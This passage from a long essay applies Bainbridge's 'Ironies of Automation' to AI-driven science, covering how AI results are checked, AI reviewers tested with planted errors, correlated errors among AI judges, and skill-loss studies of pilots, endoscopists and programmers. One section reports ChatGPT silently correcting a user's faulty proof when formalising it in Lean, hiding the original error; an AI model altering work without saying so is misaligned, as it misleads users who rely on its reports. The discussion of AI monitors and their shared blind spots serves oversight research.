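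Many people could check the counterexample at once, whereas a plant is supervised from a single control room. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a proof-checking program in an entry dated 20 July, the day they give for the announcement. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the announcement to 19 July and credits other mathematicians with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and a geometric explanation on 23 July. Anyone who could multiply polynomials could supervise the machine on this problem, so its superior ability and any loss of human skill mattered little.

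A proof of the same conjecture would have been harder to check. In 2004 a mathematician announced, after about a hundred hours of checking, that a claimed proof of the two-dimensional case was correct. According to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, a discussion page and therefore a weak source, the proof had a flaw and a planned lecture on it never took place.

Most AI-run research is even further from the easy case. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks the checks available in different fields by whether passing them guarantees that a claim is true and how easily an agent could pass them with a false claim. Formal proof ranks highest, and a language model judging its own output ranks lowest. The survey finds that most research by language-model agents falls in the lower ranks, where the check depends on interpretation, relies on a trained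 model or does not exist.

### No set point and no alarm

The reactor operator knew what temperature the reactor should be, and Bainbridge suggested displaying such target values next to the readings. A new scientific result has no target value. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When he gave Co-Scientist the problem, it returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one matched the team's unpublished conclusion. Penadés could check the list against that conclusion, but a scientist who asks an unanswered question gets the same kind of list with no known answer to check it against.

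A plant also has alarms that sound when a reading leaves its normal range, whereas a wrong scientific result usually looks like a right one, and nothing directs the reader to the error. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, observe that language models answer in the same polished, confident tone whether they are right or wrong. Vivek Natarajan, a leader of the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind's writers that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output.

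Scientists also get feedback more slowly than plant operators. Bainbridge cites a simulator study in which people operating by hand often saw the effects of their actions within seconds, soon enough to correct their own errors. She adds that people make the same types of error when they set up and monitor automatic equipment, but do not correct them without adequate feedback. In science, feedback may take years, and it may never come if nobody repeats the work. This strengthens part 3, because people learn to judge by finding out when they were wrong, and a scientist who never learns that an approved analysis was bad has no reason to check the next one differently.

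Checking a scientific result also tends to require the same skills as producing it. Medvedev and colleagues say that a researcher has to re-derive an AI-produced result before relying on it, and that the effort this takes is now what limits AI-assisted research. A scientist who can no longer do the derivation cannot do this check, which strengthens parts 2 and 3. A plant operator needs the full skill only when taking over from the automation, but a scientist needs it for every thorough check.

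Scientists who check results by deriving them again stay in practice, unlike plant operators who watch dials. Their skills are at risk mainly when they stop checking thoroughly, and the most likely reason for stopping is that there is too much to check.

### More results than anyone can check

In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one public collection. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42 percent of the main results had versions that a computer could check, and that the collection came with a warning about possible problems in the others. At a hundred hours per manuscript, the time the reader of the 2004 proof spent, the whole collection would take one person about 40 working years. Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing system at Google DeepMind, calls the problem "proof indigestion".

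Several people can check the same scientific result, which offers some protection. How much depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI research tool produces 200 analyses and gets 4 percent of them wrong, which makes 8 errors. Three scientists check all 200, and each misses half the errors. If their misses are independent, each error has a ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 chance of getting past all three, so on average 1 of the 8 gets through. If all three miss the same errors, 4 get through, as many as if only one scientist had checked.

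A common-mode error is one that several checkers miss for the same reason. Three scientists might miss the same error because they all learned a method from the same textbook or asked the same chatbot.

Now suppose the tool produces 2,000 analyses containing 80 errors, and the scientists still have time to check only 200 analyses. About 72 of the errors are in analyses that nobody opens. If the scientists check independently, they miss 1 of the other 8, so about 73 errors remain. If they all miss the same errors, 76 remain. At this volume, the number of analyses people can check matters much more than how well they check them.

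Checking a random sample still tells the scientists something about the rest. The three independent scientists would find about 7 errors in their 200 analyses and could infer that the other 1,800 contain 60 or more. They would know not to rely on the batch, even without knowing which of those analyses were wrong. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims.

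### Confidence scores

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a gradual decline in performance is hard for the person monitoring them to notice. Engineers of her time listed this "graceful degradation" among the advantages of people over machines, but she did not want machines to copy it. Language models' failures are unusually hard to notice, because their prose can stay fluent when their reasoning has failed.

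AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, comes closer to what she wanted. It gives a confidence score for each aspect of each prediction, and Google DeepMind says researchers value it partly because these scores help them know when to trust it and when to use other methods. A low score works like a warning light on the reactor's valve. It shows the biologist where checking time is best spent, without depending on the biologist's vigilance.

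Confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the predictions marked as 90 percent certain are right. Otherwise, scientists have to check the scores as well as the predictions. Researchers can test calibration for protein structures by comparing predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. Google DeepMind describes calibration for open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

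Even a perfectly calibrated tool leaves some errors unmarked. If it scores 1,000 results as 99 percent certain, 10 of them are wrong and look exactly like the other 990. A scientist who sensibly spends the available time on low-scoring results will never check those 10.

### AI systems as alarms

The nearest equivalent in science to Bainbridge's alarms is an AI system that reads papers and flags possible errors. Such systems can read every paper, so they address the problem of volume.

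Researchers test AI reviewing tools by planting known errors in real papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 systems, some of which were the same model at different settings. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about four cents each. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and newer models may well do better.

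Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers from astrophysics and machine learning. The best AI system on the astrophysics papers caught 71 percent of the errors, and the best on the machine learning papers caught 81 percent. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent on clean copies.

Checking by a different method helped with some errors. The coding agent Claude Code wrote and ran its own checks of the numbers and caught 91 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer that has to retrieve and read the cited papers. It caught 47 percent of the false citations in the astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. The reviewer had no such advantage on machine-learning papers, whose literature the models seemed to know better.

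An alarm of this quality would help in the example with 2,000 analyses. Suppose an AI checker flags 70 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound analyses. It then flags 56 errors and 192 sound analyses, or 248 in total. The scientists have time to read 200 of these, which contain about 45 errors, and their independent checks catch about 40 of them. About 40 errors remain, instead of 73. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also treats expert time as scarce and aims to reduce the share spent on invalid results. False alarms limit the gain, since most of the analyses the scientists read in this example are sound.

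Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails is harder to answer for AI systems that check papers than for a siren. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two small models built for reviewing or checking papers, and they caught less than 3 percent of the planted errors, even in machine learning, their own field. Three leading models given the same one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers caught between 12 and 61 percent. A scientist who used only one of these systems could not tell from the length or tone of its report how much it had missed.

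Alarms can also all miss the same errors. In Litvak's test, the 7 errors that none of the 11 systems caught were all omissions, in which he had deleted something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. From one paper he removed the information on preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Based on the systems' individual scores, fewer than one error in 6,000 would have got past all of them if they had missed errors independently, but 7 in 100 did.

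An alarm can work perfectly and still monitor the wrong thing. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, which makes it the most reliable kind of alarm available. But Lean checks a formal version of the argument, and AI systems increasingly write that version. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim in the paper, the artefact that the tool runs, and the tool's verdict. A sound tool guarantees that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim.

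*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example of how a formal check can miss an error in a user's proof. It starts with the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a faulty proof that factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When a user asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was now verified, but nothing showed the user that the original proof was wrong.

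Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest estimate in the Lean version needs five and reaches its conclusion by a different route. Lean establishes that the theorem is true but not that the paper's own argument is sound, and they take no position on whether it is. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

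Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language, so no program can catch every such mismatch. A person sometimes has to say what was meant. In a trial by Eigner and colleagues, one claim had two readings, and their tools proved one and refuted the other.

Laboratories can test their alarms as Litvak and Zubeldia did, by planting errors and counting how many the systems flag. The planted errors are in test copies, so they do not undermine trust in the real results. Loss of trust was Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures. But the test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, and Litvak stresses that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers.

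### Whether people still need to check

If AI checkers keep improving, scientists may not need to supervise them. Bainbridge gives this view some support, since she thought a computer that can generate the target values for a process should also be able to monitor it.

Human reviewers are also less reliable than the idea of a human backstop suggests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. In both, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. In the paper's own study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60 percent, compared with 48 percent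 for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but about a quarter of the issues they raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

Invented numbers can illustrate the strongest argument against having scientists check AI results for errors. If a tool gets 4 percent of its results wrong and AI checkers catch 95 percent of those errors, 0.2 percent of results contain unnoticed errors. A scientist who catches 40 percent of the remaining errors would reduce this to 0.12 percent. The scientist would have to read 10,000 results to remove 8 errors, and might do more good by running experiments. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) asks whether a paper would need several reviewers if a machine handled verification and one human expert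 judged its significance.

Medvedev and colleagues tested a more limited version, in which people still check the work but check much less of it. An AI agent proposes a model of a problem and lists its assumptions, Lean checks everything that follows from them, and a scientist reviews only the assumptions and the conclusion. Two agents solved four problems this way, including how coffee cools and how many fish live in a lake. The scientist had to read between 6 and 23 percent of the lines in each proof.

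Those lines contain the part that Lean cannot check. In one problem, someone draws ten black balls from a box of 50, and the agent has to predict the colour of the next. An informal solution can look convincing without stating which mixtures of balls were likely at the start, or that drawn balls are not put back. The formal version has to state both assumptions, and a scientist has to decide whether they are true of the actual box. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that future researchers will need a solid understanding of the world and fluency in a formal language. The method saves a lot of reading, but it leaves people with the hardest judgements and removes the derivations they might have practised on. These are parts 1 and 3 of Bainbridge's argument. The four problems were also close to textbook exercises, where good assumptions are easy to recognise.

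The main objection to removing people altogether is common-mode error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but any two of them were wrong together about 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges:

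*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.56. The three judges therefore provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93 percent of the time, barely better than one model alone, whereas a majority vote among three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

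Using different kinds of AI checker does not reliably prevent them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and so do models from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, however, models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of AI judge made many of the same errors. Adding weaker models to three strong ones gave Hossain and colleagues more independent judgements, but made the majority vote slightly less accurate.

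These studies tested preferences and grading, and shared errors may be more or less common in science. The closest evidence from science comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers. Two reviewers may agree because both are right, so overlap does not always mean shared error, but it does suggest that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than a second human does. This human advantage would shrink if human reviewers consulted the same models, and Google DeepMind notes that many already use AI secretly where journals and funders forbid it.

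Suppose three AI checkers read all 2,000 analyses in the example and each misses half of the 80 errors. If their misses are independent, 10 errors survive, but if common-mode error makes them all miss the same ones, 40 survive. A fourth checker with the same weakness will find none of those 40.

A scientist whose weaknesses differ from those of the AI checkers could find some of the errors they missed, but not many in the time available. The AI checkers have passed about 1,960 analyses, and a random 200 of these contain about 4 errors. A scientist who catches half of them finds 2. This barely reduces the number of errors, but the scientist can estimate from it that at least 1 percent of the approved results are wrong. Someone who checks a random sample of approved results without AI help is therefore one answer to the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

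This defence of human checking depends on people catching errors that all the machines miss, and none of these studies measured how often people do so. Litvak writes that a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about the missing statement on measures and exclusions, but he did not give the papers to human reviewers. The defence will also weaken if AI checkers come to miss very few of the same errors.

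*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) argues that humans should stay involved because scientific claims enter a shared record for which people and institutions have to take responsibility. To do that, they must be able to understand and contest the evidence. This is a reason to hold people accountable, but it does not make them able to find errors. A scientist who signs for results without being able to check them faces the same problem as Bainbridge's operators, who were responsible for the plant but had no chance to maintain the skills they needed.

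## Measurements of skill after a machine takes over the work

To find out whether people have lost a skill because a machine does the work, researchers have to test them without the machine. Results produced with the machine's help do not measure the person's skill alone. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, explains that such results depend on the user's ability, the information the AI supplies and how well the user combines the two. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about records of AI use at work, which cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

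Skill decay and failed skill formation, parts 2 and 3 of Bainbridge's argument, need different tests. Researchers measure decay by comparing people with their own earlier performance, and failed formation by comparing learners who had the machine with similar learners who did not. Failed formation is easier to study because researchers can randomly assign beginners to groups and test them soon afterwards, whereas decay may take years. The evidence for failed formation is therefore firmer, but it covers only short periods.

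### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours, removing different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of those hours in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots' hand-flying held up well, even though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. With both off as they arrived at an airport, they left their assigned course once in 48 chances. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be chance. They flew worst by hand when they had to abandon a landing and climb away with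 the flight director still on, making speed errors in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when the flight director was also off.

Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which all of them had trained to do and none still practised. All but one could still work the equipment well enough to tune in a beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the heading printed on their chart, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot made no such error. The others lost track of where they were and what came next, knowledge close to what Bainbridge called working storage. Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

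Casner and colleagues also switched off the cockpit's warning system without telling the pilots and made three instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots commented on it and 11 checked the other altimeters. Twelve drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check. When a heading indicator failed, only nine worked out the problem.

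The hardest failure made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, so the pilots had no correct reading to compare with. Fifteen of them followed the false speed until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. Those who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had the same doubt about simulators.

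These results change part 2 of the argument in "Ironies of Automation". The paper's main example of a fading skill was manual control, but the pilots retained that skill best. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults. This pattern is more worrying for scientists, because their checking is mostly mental work.

The study's main weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation, so some of the tasks may always have been hard for them. For an earlier baseline, Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, kept them from flying for four months and then retested them. Hand-eye skills lasted, but memory for procedures and other mental skills faded considerably. The match between the two studies makes decay a plausible explanation. But the pilots in 1971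 had stopped flying altogether, whereas an airline pilot watches a computer navigate and is supposed to check its work.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers take this as a sign that pilots who follow what the computer is doing stay in practice. It could also mean that inattentive people make more mistakes however much they practise. A single day of tests with 16 people is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

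Another case comes from office work, which is closer to what scientists do. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI in particular causes skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the search. Doctors judge the quality of the search by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

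*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with at least 2,000 colonoscopies each.

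The doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the ones closest to becoming cancer, did not change, so any additional growths the doctors missed were the less dangerous ones.

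This was a before-and-after comparison, and AI was not the only thing that changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for the year. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall in adenoma detection remained. The second group also included more men, who have adenomas more often, so the rate should have risen slightly. But the records did not give the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients, which limits any adjustment, and they did not show how long the doctors spent looking.

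The results with AI add to the doubt about whether the doctors lost skill. In the three months after the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they found without it a few months earlier. In randomized trials, such software has raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. One explanation is that the doctors had lost skill and the software made up for only part of the loss. Another is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without AI.

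Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean as a possible explanation. A clinic that has an unusually good quarter will tend to do worse in the next one, and the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, fell the most, by 12 points. But lucky and unlucky quarters should roughly cancel out over four clinics. Regression to the mean can explain why some clinics fell more than others, but it explains the overall fall only if the starting quarter was lucky for the group as a whole.

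The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell by 15 percentage points and the 14 men's by 3, though this difference could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them examined by the five women.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a lapse of effort, which the doctors could reverse as soon as they had a reason to. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the doctors' skills are unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons, because people with this much experience are unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have eroded their skills in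 that time, which makes a lapse of effort the better explanation.

A comparison with similar clinics that did not adopt AI in those months would have ruled out several of these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and called the result an early signal.

### The Norwegian trial

A newer trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori, a physician at the University of Oslo, worked on this trial and the Polish study.

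Pedersen and colleagues measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit of AI to last after it was removed, but it did not.

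The researchers attribute the difference from the Polish results to the timing of the tests. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary, which again suggests that using AI affects doctors' attention more than their ability.

The two studies' results are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish study found no change in the number of advanced adenomas. Doctors who missed only small growths could have produced both results. The Norwegian estimate is imprecise, too. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes both a rise to about 31 percent and a fall to about 23 percent, and that fall would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

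The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of these doctors disliked the software. Doctors who pay little attention to a tool have little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors' last period began long after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did only 14 to 25 examinations in that last period.

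Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem of time in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. In that study, doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using AI, and the doctors who had been best at detection improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls these results a reassuring signal.

The colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI erodes experts' skill. The Polish figures may reflect a change in the patients. If AI did cause the fall in those figures, the Norwegian results suggest that the effect wears off when people stop using AI. Mori himself told Lenharo that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

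### Programmers learning a new library

Part 3 of Bainbridge's argument has better support because researchers have tested it in randomized trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

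The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those who had not averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group without AI did better at every level of programming experience, even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second program and everyone with AI finished. On average, AI did not save a significant amount of time.

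Shen and Tamkin wanted to know whether people could still supervise code that an AI had written, so they tested debugging, code reading and concepts, but not writing code. The gap between people who had worked with AI and those who had worked without it was widest in debugging and narrowest in code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by handling it and seeing the results. The study's registered plan did not include the breakdown by question type, so the breakdown is less certain than the overall result.

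They also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted those who had AI by how they used it:

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
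| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 percent. The whole difference between the programmers with and without AI therefore came from people who let the AI do the thinking. Those who spent the most time scored lowest, so time on the task did not determine the scores. They had left the AI to work out what was wrong, which was the work that taught the others most.

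But the programmers chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may be people who learn quickly anyway. With two to seven people in each row, one unusual person can also shift an average a long way. The trial shows that access to AI lowered scores on average, but not that a programmer told to ask more questions would score higher.

The study was also small and short. The programmers took the quiz minutes after the task and were not tested again later. They were told to work as fast as they could and were paid a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the Trio library. A programmer who will need Trio every day for months might soon catch up. On the other hand, current AI agents can do such a task from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from these agents than from a chatbot, because writing questions for a chatbot takes some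 thought.

In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After an explicit warning, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check that participants followed the rules. Online studies without such a check will tend to underestimate the effect of AI, because some of the comparison group are using it too.

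### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with their textbooks and notes, a second also had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor program that encouraged them to work on the problem without simply giving them the solution.

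Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that during practice, students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than students with only textbooks, and students with an AI tutor scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group. The tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

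Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". Their trial also shows that a tool can be designed to avoid the harm. This is stronger evidence than the usage patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial, because the researchers decided which students got which tool. But the tutor taught students no more than their textbooks had, despite the very large gain in practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have badly misjudged how much students learned with either program.

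The trial covered about 15 percent of one semester's mathematics, with teenagers and a model from 2023. It gives no information about students who use AI for years, or about adults who have chosen their subject.

### Which learners lose out

Two further studies suggest that an average loss of skill can hide large differences between people. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them ask for its help, and then tested them without it again. People asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the final test. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have done worse partly because they found the puzzles hard to begin with.

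*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Stronger signs went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who had made the teams for two elite contests. The study attributes this difference to selection, because contests without AI favour people who use it to add to their practice and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. This resembles engineer Ye Tao's prediction that AI will widen the differences between researchers. The evidence is indirect because the study inferred AI use from traces. People whose progress had stalled for other reasons may also have turned to AI.

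Some learners seem to keep what they learn from AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose software suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with the software, and those who had used it kept part of that gain when it was down. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than doctors who trained without it, though the study compared only six doctors. The less experienced doctors in Norway showed no significant gain or loss.

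Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains the difference. A support agent edits the suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and handles the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. The same explanation would fit colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot and the doctor still has to examine it and decide. No study has yet tested this by varying only the feedback. If the explanation is right, an AI tool that suggests where to look in an analysis would do less harm to a student's training than one that produces a finished result.

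### From these skills to validation

These studies tested pilots, doctors, programmers, school pupils and support agents, but no working scientists or doctoral students. Their relevance to validation depends on how closely each skill tested resembles finding out whether an analysis is wrong.

Debugging most resembles the work of a supervising scientist, who has to work through code in much the same way as Shen and Tamkin's programmers to explain an odd result. Their trial therefore gives good reason to expect that a doctoral student who lets AI write an analysis using an unfamiliar method will be worse at finding its faults, at least soon afterwards. But the two tasks differ when nothing looks odd. The programmers without AI learned from errors they could see, such as a program that would not run, whereas an analysis that uses the wrong statistical test usually runs without an error. Noticing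 that something might be wrong is a separate skill, and unlike a finished analysis, a quiz that asks people to diagnose faulty code gives them a reason to suspect a fault.

The pilots' instrument failures also resemble validation because most of the pilots saw that a reading was strange but had trouble checking it against other evidence. A scientist who sees a strange value must likewise decide whether to go back to the raw data or carry on. The airspeed failure is the closest match because the pilots had no correct reading to compare with, as is true for a scientist with a new result. But the pilots were under time pressure, so a scientist with equally rusty skills would probably make fewer errors.

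Solving school mathematics problems is similar to checking a result by deriving it again. Bastani and colleagues show that practice with a chatbot can leave learners less able to do this kind of work, even when their practice work looks excellent. Doctoral students know far more than the pupils did and have more reason to learn. They may be more like the elite programmers, whose progress did not slow, but it is impossible to tell from these trials how many of them are.

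Colonoscopy is mostly a visual search, like scanning microscope images for artefacts or skimming a large batch of AI-generated results for anything unusual. It has little in common with judging whether a method suits the data, so even a confirmed loss of skill among endoscopists would be weak evidence that scientists lose that judgement. It would be better evidence that they become less attentive. A scientist who analyses some data with AI and some without it is in the same position as the Polish doctors, and may look less carefully at the data that no AI has examined.

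Bench skills such as pipetting are the laboratory counterpart of hand-flying. The pilots' results suggest that an experienced chemist could return to the bench after years of supervising robots and be only rusty. Casner and colleagues say this finding depends on the person having mastered the skill in the first place, and they warn that it may no longer hold if training changes. It therefore offers no reassurance about the newcomers who worry da Silva and colleagues, because someone who has only ever worked with the robots never mastered the bench skills.

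## Tests of how well people find errors in machine output

Medical researchers planted errors in papers to test human reviewers years before AI tools could write or review papers. Their results give a baseline for how well scientists check each other's work.

### Peer reviewers without AI

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers. Over the course of the study, they sent all three to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often found biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments.

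So *c*, the share of errors that a checker catches, was about 0.3. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, gives a similar range, between a quarter and a third, for controlled trials of this kind. Reviewers seem no better at finding faults that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in one set of randomized trials.

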